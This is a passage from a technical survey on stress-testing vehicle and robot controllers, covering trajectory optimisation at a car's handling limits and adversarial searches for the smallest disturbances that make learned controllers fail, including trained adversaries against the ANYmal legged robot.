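Let $\xi$ stand for a curve $(\alpha,\mu)$ and $h(\xi)$ for its cost. Since $\mathcal P$ supplies a possible motion for every curve near the current one, the optimiser can minimise $g(\xi)=h(\mathcal P(\xi))$ without treating the equations of motion as a separate constraint. From a possible motion $\xi_i$, it proceeds as follows:

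1. Design a gain $K$ that stabilises the plant around $\xi_i$.
2. Linearise the equations of motion around $\xi_i$. Among the small changes $\zeta$ that satisfy the linearised equations, find the one that minimises $Dh(\xi_i)\cdot\zeta+\tfrac12D^2g(\xi_i)(\zeta,\zeta)$, a quadratic approximation to the change in cost.
3. Try the full step, $\gamma=1$, and shorten it until the projected motion $\mathcal P(\xi_i+\gamma\zeta)$ costs sufficiently less than $\xi_i$.
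4. Take that motion as $\xi_{i+1}$ and repeat.

Step 2 is a linear-quadratic control problem, which the optimiser can solve by integrating a matrix equation backwards from the end of the manoeuvre. If the quadratic approximation has no minimum, the optimiser replaces its second-derivative term with a positive one, which it can build from the weights $Q$, $R$ and $P_1$ when the cost is least-squares. *GoPRONTO* (2021) describes a discrete-time version and a first-order variant that replaces the second derivatives with the identity matrix. Every $\xi_i$ is a motion that the model can perform, so the calculation gives a usable test manoeuvre even if it is interrupted.

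Newton descent still finds only a local minimum, so Rucco and colleagues begin with a mild version of the manoeuvre, for which the quasi-static guess is good. They solve that problem, make the desired curve slightly more aggressive, and start the next calculation from the previous solution. They compare this gradual morphing to how a test driver learns what a car can do. The intermediate solutions also give the tester a series of increasingly difficult manoeuvres.

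Morphing is a form of continuation that raises the speed or acceleration in fixed steps and does not follow the solution round a fold. If the solution disappears, the next calculation may jump to a quite different manoeuvre. A tester can check for this by looking for sudden changes between neighbouring solutions and by repeating the series from the hardest version back to the mildest.

### The chicane and the test track

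In the first test, the car entered a chicane at 150 kilometres per hour. The desired motion came from Adams/Car, a commercial simulator that models a car as many connected parts. Its simulated driver took the chicane as fast as possible without exceeding a chosen acceleration limit. Rucco and colleagues first set this limit to 50 per cent of its final value, then raised it to 100 per cent in steps of 10 percentage points, solving the least-squares problem each time.

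At the final setting, Rucco and colleagues' much simpler car model stayed within 0.1 metres of the desired path. Its forward speed differed from that of the Adams car by less than 0.36 metres per second, and its sideways speed by less than 0.07. The loads on the front and rear wheels also matched, apart from a rapid oscillation that they attribute to the suspension, which their model leaves out.

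The Adams car had already driven the chicane, so a realistic car could perform the desired motion. The close match supports the simpler model, but it does not show the car's limit, because the acceleration cap was a setting in Adams. *On a reduced-order two-track car model including longitudinal and lateral load transfer* (Rucco, Notarstefano and Hauser, 2013) later repeats the comparison with a four-wheel model. In a standard lane change at 100 kilometres per hour, that model stayed within 0.2 metres of the Adams path.

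In the second test, the car's target is to follow a real test track at a constant 30 metres per second, which is impossible because the last bend would need more sideways acceleration than the tyres can provide. Morphing starts at 25 metres per second and raises the target speed by 1 metre per second at a time. In the final solution, the car moves to the right before the last bend to make its path less curved, slows down and reaches the tyre limit. As it leaves the bend, it needs less sideways force, so the tyres have grip left to speed up again.

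The model with load transfer has to brake earlier than the one without. Braking shifts weight off the rear wheels, which produce all the longitudinal force in this test because the front wheels' slip is fixed at zero. A controller that brakes too late could therefore pass a test in a simulator without load transfer. The difference may not be the same size in an ordinary car, because most of its braking comes from the front wheels, which gain load.

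The car reaches the tyre limit in this test without any explicit constraint on tyre force. The equations of motion already include the limit, because the tyre force in them cannot exceed its peak at any steering angle.

### Barrier terms for explicit constraints

Road edges and obstacles do not appear in the equations of motion, so they must be added to the optimisation as constraints $c(x,u)\le0$. One approach adds the barrier term $-\varepsilon\log(-c)$ to the objective being minimised. The term grows without bound as the motion approaches the constraint boundary, and reducing $\varepsilon$ lets the solution get closer to it.

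The 50-metre bend shows the effect. A quarter turn is 78.5 metres long and takes $78.5/v$ seconds, and the tyres require $v\le21.0$. Minimising

$$\frac{78.5}{v}-\varepsilon\log(21.0-v)$$

gives a speed of 17.2 metres per second for $\varepsilon=1$, 20.5 for 0.1 and 20.95 for 0.01. A tester who stopped at the first value would underestimate the plant's limit by almost a fifth.

For a whole trajectory, the plain logarithm causes trouble. It is undefined as soon as a trial motion violates the constraint anywhere, and the projection can turn a curve that respects the constraint into a motion that breaks it. Hauser and Saccon (2006), in *A barrier function method for the optimization of trajectory functionals with constraints*, developed a version that avoids this. With $z=-c$ as the remaining margin, it uses

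$$\beta_\delta(z)=\begin{cases}-\log z, & z>\delta,\\[4pt]\tfrac12\left[\left(\dfrac{z-2\delta}{\delta}\right)^2-1\right]-\log\delta, & z\le\delta.\end{cases}$$

Below the small margin $\delta$, a parabola replaces the logarithm, so the penalty for a violation is finite and the optimiser can correct it. The optimiser typically solves the problem with $\varepsilon=\delta=1$, then repeatedly divides both parameters by ten and solves again, starting from the previous solution. Once $\delta$ is much smaller than a given violation, each further division multiplies the penalty for that violation by about ten.

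Häusler, Saccon and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Optimal Motion Planning for Multiple Robotic Vehicles with Collision Avoidance*, found that this barrier rewards a vehicle for staying far from obstacles, because the logarithm makes the term negative for $z>1$. On long routes with few obstacles, this reward can outweigh the energy that the planner should be saving. They replace positive values of $z$ with $\tanh z$, which never exceeds 1, so the reward disappears. The uncorrected barrier would make a test too easy if the tester wants the vehicle to pass close to an obstacle.

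### Minimum-time problems

In a minimum-time problem, the optimiser minimises the travel time $T$ instead of trying to match a desired speed, and the constraints keep the car on the road. Rucco, Notarstefano and Hauser (2015), in *An Efficient Minimum-Time Trajectory Generation Strategy for Two-Track Car Vehicles*, combine the projection operator with lane boundaries, steering and tyre limits, and a requirement that every wheel stay on the ground. They tested the method on a right-angle turn and a real track, and report that the predicted motion matched that of a commercial vehicle simulator. *Computing minimum-time trajectories for quadrotors via transverse coordinates* (2017) applies the projection operator and barrier terms to drones.

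The calculation is much simpler if the path is fixed in advance. *Minimum lap time optimization and simulation* (2021) describes a method that starts at the tightest point of each bend, where the curvature and the greatest sideways acceleration determine the speed. From there it calculates speeds backwards along the braking boundary of the acceleration-limit diagram and forwards along the accelerating boundary, then joins the speed curves where they cross between bends. For the 50-metre bend, a car arriving at 30 metres per second must start braking about 26 metres before it.

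Fixing the path in advance can rule out a faster one, so Veneri and Massaro let the optimiser vary the path between the road borders, while the diagram limits the accelerations.

Some trajectory optimisation problems have no best solution, because for any manoeuvre there is another with a slightly lower cost. Rucco, Hauser and Notarstefano found signs of this while working on a minimum-time problem for a car, and reproduced it in a simple braking problem with limited inputs and a quadratic cost. A solver may still stop and return an answer, so a tester should check that the manoeuvre stays the same when the solver uses smaller steps or a stricter tolerance.

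### Direct collocation

Direct collocation divides the manoeuvre into time steps and treats the states and commands at all the grid points as unknowns. The equations of motion become constraints between neighbouring points. With the trapezoidal rule and a step of $h$, for example, they are

$$x_{i+1}-x_i=\frac h2\big(f(x_i,u_i)+f(x_{i+1},u_{i+1})\big).$$

A general-purpose solver then adjusts all the unknowns together. Its early guesses need not satisfy the equations of motion, so an unstable system does not amplify errors over the course of the manoeuvre, as it would if the solver varied only the commands. Limits on speed, position or steering are further constraints at each grid point.

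Velenis and Tsiotras, in *Minimum Time vs Maximum Exit Velocity Path Optimization During Cornering*, applied trajectory optimisation to a tight right-angle corner. The car's centre of mass has to stay between arcs of 8 and 10 metres radius, with short straights before and after. Each axle can deliver up to 1,000 newton-metres of torque in either direction, and the front wheels can turn by 0.7 radians, about 40 degrees. Their full model has 12 state variables and three commands, so with a grid of 100 points the solver would have 1,500 unknowns to find.

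One calculation minimised travel time, and another maximised the speed at the exit. In the first, the car took 2.49 seconds and left the corner at 11.5 metres per second. In the second, it took 3.4 seconds and left at 13 metres per second. There the car first turns slightly away from the corner, reaches the outer edge of the road and then aims for the inside, which lets it accelerate before the corner ends.

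The times are not directly comparable, because the car entered at 10 metres per second in the first calculation and 8 in the second. Velenis and Tsiotras chose these as the highest entry speeds at which their solver converged. A speed chosen this way may be below the plant's limit, since a better first guess might let the solver converge at a faster entry.

The solver checks constraints only at the grid points. At 30 metres per second and a step of 0.1 seconds, the car travels 3 metres between checks, so it could clip a narrow obstacle without the solver detecting it. Häusler and colleagues use an integrator with a variable step size instead of a fixed grid. With collocation, the tester can simulate the computed commands in much smaller steps and check the constraints again.

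### What active constraints and multipliers tell a tester

A constraint is active where the solution touches it. Its Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the lowest achievable objective value would fall if the limit moved outwards slightly. Most collocation solvers return the multipliers with the solution, and a barrier method estimates them as $\lambda\approx\varepsilon/(-c)$.

In the minimum-time version of the 50-metre bend, the tyre limit is active and $\lambda$ is 0.18 seconds per metre per second, so raising the permitted speed by 1 metre per second would save about 0.18 seconds. Raising the friction coefficient by 0.01 would save 0.02 seconds. The multiplier is accurate only for small changes. For a drop in friction from 0.9 to 0.8, it gives an increase of 0.21 seconds, close to the true 0.23. If friction drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the estimate is 0.83 seconds and the true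 increase is 1.28.

In a full manoeuvre, each constraint has a multiplier at every instant, which is zero whenever the vehicle is strictly within that constraint. A plot of the multipliers shows which limit affects each part of the manoeuvre and where a small loss of grip or steering would reduce performance most, so it suggests where to place disturbances. If a constraint is inactive throughout, moving it slightly does not change the computed manoeuvre.

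The multiplier measures how much a limit affects travel time, so crossing a limit with a small multiplier can still cause a crash. Multipliers also describe only the best motion the optimiser found, and a learned controller that takes another line may run into other limits. Finding those requires a search with that controller in the loop.

A limit built into the equations of motion, such as the peak of a tyre curve, has no multiplier of its own. Velenis and Tsiotras instead compare the friction each tyre uses with its maximum. In their minimum-time solution, the front tyre is at its maximum throughout and the rear tyre is for most of the corner. Near the exit, the rear tyre has spare grip that the car cannot use to accelerate, because the front tyre is already using all its grip to stop the car rotating. More rear grip would not help there, but a slippery patch under the front wheels would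 leave the car slower or still rotating.

In the same solution, the car did not reach the road edges at the entry or exit, because a wider line would have allowed more speed but made the route longer.

### Solutions that include drifting

In a third calculation, Velenis and Tsiotras gave the car equal weight on both axles and reduced the tyres' sideways grip. The solution with the highest exit speed then included about 1.5 seconds of stable drifting, with the car pointing well away from its direction of travel. Many minimum-time calculations use distance along the road instead of time as the independent variable, because the distance is known in advance and the travel time is not. According to Velenis and Tsiotras, those equations fail at the large slip angles that occur in drifting, so they kept time as the variable.

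Goldschmeding (2019), in *Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization for a Scaled Vehicle*, studied drifting with a model fitted to measurements from a one-tenth-scale car. He first optimised the manoeuvre using a simplified car model and smooth curves with few parameters. That solution was the initial guess for a second optimisation with the more accurate model. This is an alternative to morphing in which the manoeuvre stays the same while the model becomes more realistic from one optimisation to the next.

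For a single corner, Goldschmeding found that drifting made the car more manoeuvrable at high speed and on slippery surfaces. During a drift, the rear tyres' driving force helps control the car's rotation as well as its speed. A test that counts every large slip angle as a loss of control would therefore fail a learned controller for what may be the best manoeuvre available. A test can avoid this mistake by checking whether the car stays on the road and recovers from the slide.

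## Finding the smallest disturbance that makes a controller fail

Letting a trajectory optimiser choose the steering and braking shows what the car can do. To test a particular controller, the tester lets that controller issue the commands and has the optimiser choose everything else: the starting state, the wind, the sensor errors and the operator's requests. The optimiser searches for the mildest combination that makes the closed loop fail.

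### The minimal-disturbance problem

Let $w_k$ be the disturbance at step $k$, $v_k$ the sensor error and $r_k$ the reference. With the controller $\pi$ fixed, the problem is

$$\min_{x_0,\,w,\,v,\,r}\ \big\|(x_0-\bar x,\ w,\ v,\ r-\bar r)\big\|$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1}=f\big(x_k,\ \pi(x_k+v_k,\,r_k),\ w_k\big),\qquad \min_{k\le N}\ \ell(x_k)\le 0 .$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar r$ are the normal starting state and reference, and $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest failure, as before. The last condition requires the plant to leave the safe set within $N$ steps.

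The size in the first line mixes quantities with different units, so the tester has to scale them. For the pendulum with the weak motor and the clipped controller with $k=10$ and $d=2$, the rod falls after a single push of just over 1.56 radians per second, under a steady outside torque of about 1.0 newton-metres, or with a constant angle-sensor error of 0.21 radians. If pushes in service reach 2 radians per second, outside torques 0.5 newton-metres and sensor errors 0.05 radians, dividing by these values gives sizes of 0.78, 2.0 and 4.2. Only the push has a size below 1, so only the push is a realistic threat on its own.

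The timing of a disturbance can matter as much as its size. When the damping is reduced to $d=0.2$, a steady torque must still reach about 1.0 newton-metres to topple the rod. A torque that always pushes in the direction the rod is moving can topple it with only about 0.13 newton-metres, because each push makes the swing larger. With $d=2$, this timing barely reduces the torque required. Random pushes rarely match the rod's motion in this way, so a random test could easily miss the weakness.

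For a linear system, a formula gives the smallest destabilising disturbance that reacts to the plant through a feedback law, the kind Glenn and Reid (2026) consider in *H∞ Minimal Destabilizing Feedback for Vulnerability Analysis and Attack Design*. If $\|G\|$ is the largest factor by which the closed loop amplifies a steady oscillation, no stable linear feedback with a gain below $1/\|G\|$ can destabilise the loop, and some feedback with exactly that gain brings it to the stability boundary. For the lightly damped pendulum, the rod swings by up to 1.29 radians per newton-metre, so the critical gain is about 0.77 newton-metres per radian. A torque of 0.2 newton-metres for each radian per second of the rod's speed has about this gain at the rod's natural frequency, and it exactly cancels the controller's damping.

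Glenn and Reid show that a nonlinear system can remain stable under the minimal feedback, because the feedback only moves an eigenvalue onto the stability boundary. They prove that any slightly larger gain makes the equilibrium unstable. The formula is quick to evaluate and gives a good first guess, but it applies to small motions near the equilibrium and does not include the motor's torque limit.

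In practice, testers often fix a maximum disturbance size $\varepsilon$ and search within that limit for the disturbance that brings the plant closest to failure. They then lower $\varepsilon$ if the controller fails or raise it if it doesn't. Each failure proves that the smallest disturbance that causes failure is no larger than $\varepsilon$, but finding no failure does not prove that it is larger.

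To check whether a disturbance that makes the controller fail would defeat any controller, the tester can keep the disturbance the same and use a trajectory optimiser to choose the commands. If the optimiser keeps the plant safe, the controller may be at fault, although the optimiser has the advantage of being given the whole disturbance in advance.

### Gradient search for the worst starting state

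If the only unknown is the starting state, the problem is small enough for a simple gradient method. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, adapted one from image recognition, where researchers use it to find small changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. Let $g_T(x_0)$ be the state after $T$ steps, with the target at zero. They solve

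$$\max_{\|x_0\|\le r}\ L(x_0),\qquad L(x_0)=\|g_T(x_0)\|^2,$$

which looks within a ball of radius $r$ for the start that ends furthest from the target. If even the worst start found ends close to the target, they enlarge the ball. Otherwise they shrink it. The final radius is their estimate of how far the region of attraction extends in every direction.

When the simulator supplies derivatives, one run forwards and one pass backwards give the whole gradient. Let $F_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of the closed loop's step from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$. Starting from $p_T=2x_T$, the backward pass computes

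$$p_k=F_k^{T}\,p_{k+1},$$

and $p_0$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the starting state. The next guess is $x_0=r\,p_0/\|p_0\|$, the point on the surface of the ball in the direction of the gradient. This rule assumes that the worst start lies on the surface, which is reasonable when the ball only just reaches the edge of the region of attraction.

If derivatives are unavailable, the tester can estimate the gradient by nudging each starting variable in turn and simulating again, which takes $n+1$ runs for $n$ variables. The number of runs does not depend on the number of sensor readings. One of the pendulum controllers that Havens and colleagues tested receives two camera images containing 42,336 numbers in total, but the pendulum has two state variables, so each gradient takes three runs.

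They used this nudging version in all their reported tests. On a pendulum controlled by a small network, their estimate covered several times the area that an earlier proof-based method had certified for the same controller. They also tested a pole on a cart, where the estimated radius was 0.181 for a network that receives the state directly and 0.283 for one that receives images. With a second pole hinged to the end of the first, the radii fell to 0.034 and 0.077.

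These estimates can be too large, which is more dangerous than being too small. In the single-pole tests, the balls contained starting states from which the controller failed. A gradient search may stop at a local maximum and miss the worst start, and the check that the final state is close enough to the target can pass a run that later diverges. The smaller proof-based region doesn't have these problems, provided its model is right.

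Havens and colleagues tested how the method scales on an artificial system with up to 1,000 state variables and a known region of attraction. The largest case took less than four hours on a laptop, and the estimates were only slightly too large. However, every trajectory in this system runs straight towards or away from the target. The trajectories of a robot with 1,000 state variables would bend and tangle, and the search would probably have many more local maxima to avoid.

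### Why gradients degrade near the edge

At the edge of the region of attraction, a tiny change in the start decides between recovery and failure. Near the pendulum's unstable equilibrium at 0.41 radians, a saddle, motions with the motor at full torque move apart at a rate of

$$\sqrt{15\cos\theta^{*}}\approx3.7\ \text{per second}.$$

A small error therefore grows by a factor of about 1,700 in two seconds and about 100 million in five. Near upright, the controller with $k=10$ and $d=2$ shrinks an error by a factor of about 3 million in five seconds.

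A plot of the final state against the initial push is therefore nearly flat until the limit, where it changes steeply. For the system to stay near the saddle for two seconds, the push has to match the limit to within roughly a thousandth of a radian per second. For five seconds, it has to match to within about a hundred-millionth. Almost every push that a search tries falls in the flat region, where the gradient is practically zero. If a push does land on the steep part, the gradient is so large that the next step overshoots.

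Havens and colleagues found that with an ordinary gradient step, their search slowed down as they lengthened the simulation, because the final states had almost settled and the gradients had shrunk. Their surface rule uses only the gradient's direction, so its speed hardly changed. The rule does not remove the steep gradients elsewhere, though, and the gradient's direction becomes unreliable when numerical errors grow. Most neural-network software uses single-precision arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, so a rounding error near the pendulum's saddle can grow as large as the state itself within five seconds.

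When the motor is saturated, a small error in the angle reading does not change its output, so the gradient with respect to that reading is zero. A larger error could bring the motor out of saturation and make the rod fall, but the zero gradient cannot be used to find that error.

### Shorter horizons and multiple shooting

Short runs give the search useful gradients, because errors near the saddle grow only about sixfold in half a second. But a short run can end before a rod that is certain to fall has done so, so the tester can score the final state by its distance from the plant's limit. For an outward-moving rod between upright and the saddle, a suitable score is $\omega^2-\omega_{\max}(\theta)^2$, where $\omega_{\max}$ is the greatest outward speed that the motor can stop from that tilt. Most plants have no formula for this limit. For those, the tester can lengthen the runs gradually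 and start each search from the previous solution.

Multiple shooting keeps the long run but cuts it into short segments. The state $s_j$ at the start of each segment becomes an extra unknown, and the solver has to make the segments join up:

$$s_{j+1}=\Phi(s_j,w_j),$$

where $\Phi$ simulates one segment with the controller included. With segments of a quarter of a second, a five-second pendulum test has 20 segments, and an error near the saddle grows by only about 2.5 times within each. The solver adjusts all the segments together, so it never has to propagate an error through the whole five seconds. Until it finishes, the segments do not meet and the motion is not a real one, so the tester should replay the final disturbance in an ordinary simulation. A replay that ends differently from the solver's answer usually means that the run passes very close to the edge.

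Direct collocation shortens each segment to a single time step. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, used it to attack a neural controller that holds a magnet in the air above a coil. The solver chooses the commanded height over time. Under two of the requirements, whenever the magnet is too far from the commanded height, it must get close again within two seconds and stay close for one second.

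One method treats the magnet and its controller as a single unknown system. After each experiment, it fits a network to the recorded motion, turns the network into a short formula, and uses a solver to find the command sequence that violates the requirement most strongly according to the formula. It then tries the sequence on the original system. If the system passes, the predicted violation was a false alarm, and the method adds the new recording to the data and repeats. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also searches a network model but excludes false alarms from the next search.

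The solver needs a smooth score, and the robustness of a requirement contains minima and maxima, which have kinks. *D4+* (2025) gives this as a reason for avoiding gradients altogether. Kötz and colleagues instead replace each minimum by

$$-\frac1\kappa\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-\kappa a_i},$$

which is smooth and always slightly too low. For $m$ equal values it is too low by $(\log m)/\kappa$. With their setting of $\kappa=2$ and 100 time points, that can amount to 2.3, so the final experiment on the original system is essential.

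Both of these settling requirements failed within four rounds in all ten repetitions. A third requirement, on how the magnet settles in the first three seconds, failed in six of the ten. The method needed about as many experiments as other leading tools, or fewer. But its counterexamples change the commanded height rapidly. If the command jumps often enough, no controller can settle in time, so some of these failures may be due to the requirement rather than the network. Limiting how fast the command may change, or penalizing the size of the changes, would make the test fairer.

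### Searching without gradients

Many simulators don't supply derivatives, and estimating them by nudging one variable at a time takes many simulator runs when the disturbance varies over time. A ten-second test with three disturbance values and 50 updates a second has 1,500 unknowns. Describing the disturbance with fewer numbers makes the search easier for every method. A single gust, for example, can be described by just its start time, duration, direction and strength.

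An evolutionary search, like the one that found the worst starting states for the pendulum, can also search for disturbances, and it works even when the objective has jumps or kinks. It often needs thousands of simulations, but these can run in parallel, so it is a sensible default when each one takes a fraction of a second.

Bayesian optimisation suits tests that are slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the score of each untried disturbance and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tests the disturbance that seems most likely to score low or the one with the most uncertain prediction. This can find a failure in tens or hundreds of runs, but Kötz and colleagues note that it works poorly with many unknowns. The usual models also assume that the score varies smoothly, so they can miss a narrow region of failures.

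Both methods normally simulate every candidate from the beginning. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) avoids this by growing a tree of partial simulations, one branch at a time. The method uses techniques from robot motion planning and treats the controller as a black box. It was more effective than the alternatives tested at finding failures in a neural network that steers a car around obstacles. A tree is most useful when failures take many steps to develop, because many candidates can share the same early steps.

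A search can also try unfamiliar behaviour. FalsifyAI, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes as the first method of this kind for neural controllers, keeps a queue of inputs that activate the network in new ways, then searches from each one for lower robustness. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) first prove that whole groups of behaviours are safe, then search only the rest. They tested this on conventional control programs with a few branches. A neural network has far more cases to check, so the method would need adapting.

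If the controller picks from a short list of commands, a tester can search exactly for the smallest sensor error that makes it fail. At each state, a network verifier computes the smallest error that would make the controller pick each of the other commands. The search builds a tree of these choices and always extends the path whose largest error so far is smallest. The first failure it reaches is therefore the one that needs the least error, up to the verifier's precision. If the tester stops early, the search still gives a lower bound on that error, which the other methods in this section cannot do. However, with five commands and 15 steps, the tree can have 30 billion paths.

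### Adaptive stress testing and trained adversaries

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. The tester supplies a probability model of the disturbances, and a search program chooses them step by step. The program earns the logarithm of each disturbance's probability and pays a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. For independent, normally distributed disturbances with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total log-probability is

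$$\text{constant}-\frac1{2\sigma^2}\sum_k\|w_k\|^2 ,$$

so the most likely failure is also the smallest one, measured by the sum of squares. Koren and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in 2018 and looked for pedestrian movements that lead to a crash. It is worth the effort when there are good data on the disturbances, because the answer is only as believable as the probability model. It gives the likeliest way to fail and leaves open how often failures happen.

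Reinforcement learning can carry out this search, and it can also train an adversary, a second network that observes the plant and chooses the next disturbance. An adversary can react to the plant and attack from many starting states, whereas a fixed sequence of gusts works from only one. However, it needs a full training run, which the tester has to repeat whenever the controller changes. An adversary therefore makes most sense when the controller has already passed the searches that need less computation, or when the tester wants a steady supply of hard cases for retraining.

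Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, developed an adversary that needs no training beforehand. It sets each disturbance to a weighted sum of the controller's recent commands and adjusts the weights during the run. For linear plants with quadratic costs, they prove that its average shortfall per step against the best fixed weights shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The method needs a model of the plant but no access to the controller's code. In simulations where it generated wind for a popular drone controller, it outperformed several standard disturbance generators. However, it maximises the controller's cost, and a drone that tracks its path badly can have a high cost without crashing.

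### Attacking a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries against controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves, had used one of these controllers, and it rarely failed in the field.

They first decided which disturbances were realistic. The adversary used against this controller could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways and the commanded turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second. It could also falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees about each axis, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons along each axis, about the weight of 1.5 kilograms. Each disturbance took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to its maximum. They set the 3-degree limit because motion-capture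 cameras showed that the orientation estimate was wrong by almost 3 degrees at times when the robot walked on a flat indoor floor.

The adversary loses a point for every step that the robot stays up. Because falls are rare early in training, it also earns small rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and driving its motors past their torque limits. Left to itself, such an adversary jumps back and forth between its extreme values, which real sensor errors seldom do. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a smoothness penalty,

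$$\lambda\prod_i\|W_i\|_\infty ,$$

where $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$. For the activation functions they assume, the product bounds how much the adversary's output can change when its input changes by one unit. A small product therefore gives a smooth attack.

The choice of the adversary's reward was crucial. When Shi and colleagues gave the adversary the negative of the controller's reward, it never made the robot fall. The controller's reward mostly measures how well the robot follows commands, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly.

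The comparison between the learned adversary and standard push tests used a simpler controller, trained without random pushes of this kind. The robot walked at 0.4 metres per second on flat simulated ground, and each method could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. The standard tests applied a random constant push, a new random push every two seconds, a maximum push in a random direction every two seconds, or a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. In 1,000 trials, none of the standard tests made the robot fall, while the learned adversary made it fall every time.

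The adversary could choose a new push at every control step, but this advantage alone does not explain its success. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks, which controlled the pushes and some of the speed commands. Three succeeded, with average times to a fall of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to five updates a second, and without access to the joint measurements, needed 1.38 seconds, although it had far more practice than the volunteers.

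With the competition controller, the robot withstood false orientation readings, changed commands and pushes within the permitted ranges when each was applied alone, but any two together made it fall. A test plan that varies one kind of disturbance at a time would have missed these failures. On stairs, the simulated adversary first turned the robot towards the edge and then used the step to trip it.

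### The trial on the real robot

Shi and colleagues left the pushes out of the hardware trial because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. They attacked only the speed commands and the orientation estimate, on flat ground, and stopped the run before the robot could damage itself. In both simulation and reality, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up when they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees.

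The agreement is encouraging, but the paper reports only outcomes and not the number of hardware trials, so there is no failure rate to compare. The 2-degree result also comes from a weakened copy of the 3-degree attack. An adversary trained for 2 degrees might have succeeded in another way, so the smallest error that makes the controller fail could be lower than the trial suggests.

### Retraining and attacking again

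Shi and colleagues then retrained the competition controller with the adversary active in 5 per cent of the simulated runs. They kept the share small because too many attacks make a controller overcautious. The retrained controller followed speed commands about as well as before, and its average errors changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on four types of terrain.

They trained new adversaries against the retrained controller and allowed orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. None made the robot fall, in simulation or on hardware, even when an operator pushed the real robot at the same time. They again report only success or failure, not rates.

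An experiment with the simpler controller shows why a failed second attack is weak evidence of safety. Shi and colleagues deliberately trained that controller with pushes mainly from the front and back. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, it resisted those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. Each adversary tends to settle on one strategy, so one that fails may have learned the wrong one. Training several adversaries with different rewards helps. By changing the reward weights, Shi and colleagues obtained adversaries that made the robot fall over, hit its own leg or overload a knee motor.

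They also used adversaries to compare controllers. They trained each adversary to work with any permitted push strength, then lowered that strength until the robot stayed up, to estimate the weakest pushes that would make it fall. A controller trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, and retraining against an adversary raised the limit further. A stronger adversary could lower any of these limits. The method is not limited to neural networks, since it also toppled a simulated robot whose controller used model predictive control.

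### Work since 2024

Later studies have extended trained adversaries to other methods and robots. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground and among obstacles. Its adversary receives the negative of the controller's reward, which produced no falls when Shi and colleagues used it, so a large drop in the controller's reward does not necessarily mean that the robot fell. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses selective adversarial training to make humanoid robots' movements more robust.

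*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites the ANYmal study as evidence that attackers can exploit weak moments in a robot's stride, such as just after it puts a foot down, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether timing within the stride made a difference. The idea is plausible, since fewer feet on the ground leave a smaller area of support, and the adversary against the competition controller could observe the phase of the stride. A tester could test the idea by shifting a successful attack by a fraction of a stride and checking whether the robot still falls.

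## Which vehicle methods carry over to learned controllers, and which fail

Methods for cars at their limits rely on assumptions about the car and whatever steers it. Rucco and colleagues, for example, use smooth, known equations, describe every steady turn with two numbers, and work up from an easy manoeuvre to the hardest in small steps. These assumptions suit a car steered by an optimiser, but a trained network breaks some of them. A test that relies on a broken assumption can pass a controller that later fails in use.

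### The plant's limit and the controller's limit

Acceleration-limit diagrams and trajectory optimisation measure the plant's limit, but a learned controller may fail well inside it.

In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) trained a network in simulation to race a one-tenth-scale car, and it learned to drift in the process. They then trained it further to regain control of a sliding car on a straight road. They tested it from 294 starting states, with up to 80 degrees of sideslip and rotation rates of up to 745 degrees per second. The network recovered the car from 109 of these states, compared with 43 for a model predictive controller and 38 for the Stanley controller, a simple law that steers to correct the car's heading and sideways position at constant speed.

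The network failed from one of the 38 states that the Stanley controller recovered from. The car can recover from that state, so the network is at fault. Stanley also failed from the other 184 states where the network failed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the car could have recovered from them, and nobody has a formula for the boundary of the recoverable states. The overall recovery rate of 37 per cent doesn't show this either. Ilie and colleagues widened the grid until no controller could recover from its corners, so the rate depends on where they stopped, and they use it only to compare controllers.

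A tester can reduce the uncertainty by pooling results from different controllers. If any controller recovers from a state, that state is within the plant's limit, so at least 110 states are within it here. For each remaining state, a trajectory optimiser can search for a recovery. If it finds one, a better controller might have recovered too.

### Smooth, known equations

Like ReLU networks, plant models can have jumps or corners that disrupt Newton's method and gradient searches. Goldschmeding replaced a discontinuity in his tyre model with a smooth approximation when he analysed steady drifts. Ilie and colleagues built a simulator that provides no derivatives, so they used an evolutionary search to fit it to their real car.

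A search may have hit a corner if it stalls, or if it gives very different answers when started from nearly identical guesses. The remedies are the same as for a ReLU network.

Equations that are only partly known are harder to make up for. To match the simulator to the car, Ilie and colleagues had to estimate 29 parameters, 21 of them for the tyres. They replayed recorded commands in windows of 1.5 seconds and adjusted the parameters until the simulated motion matched the measured motion. Such short windows suit a controller that reacts 100 times a second, but tracing steady states is more demanding because it depends on where the model settles after a long time. A small, constant error in a tyre force might hardly matter over 1.5 seconds but still move a fold.

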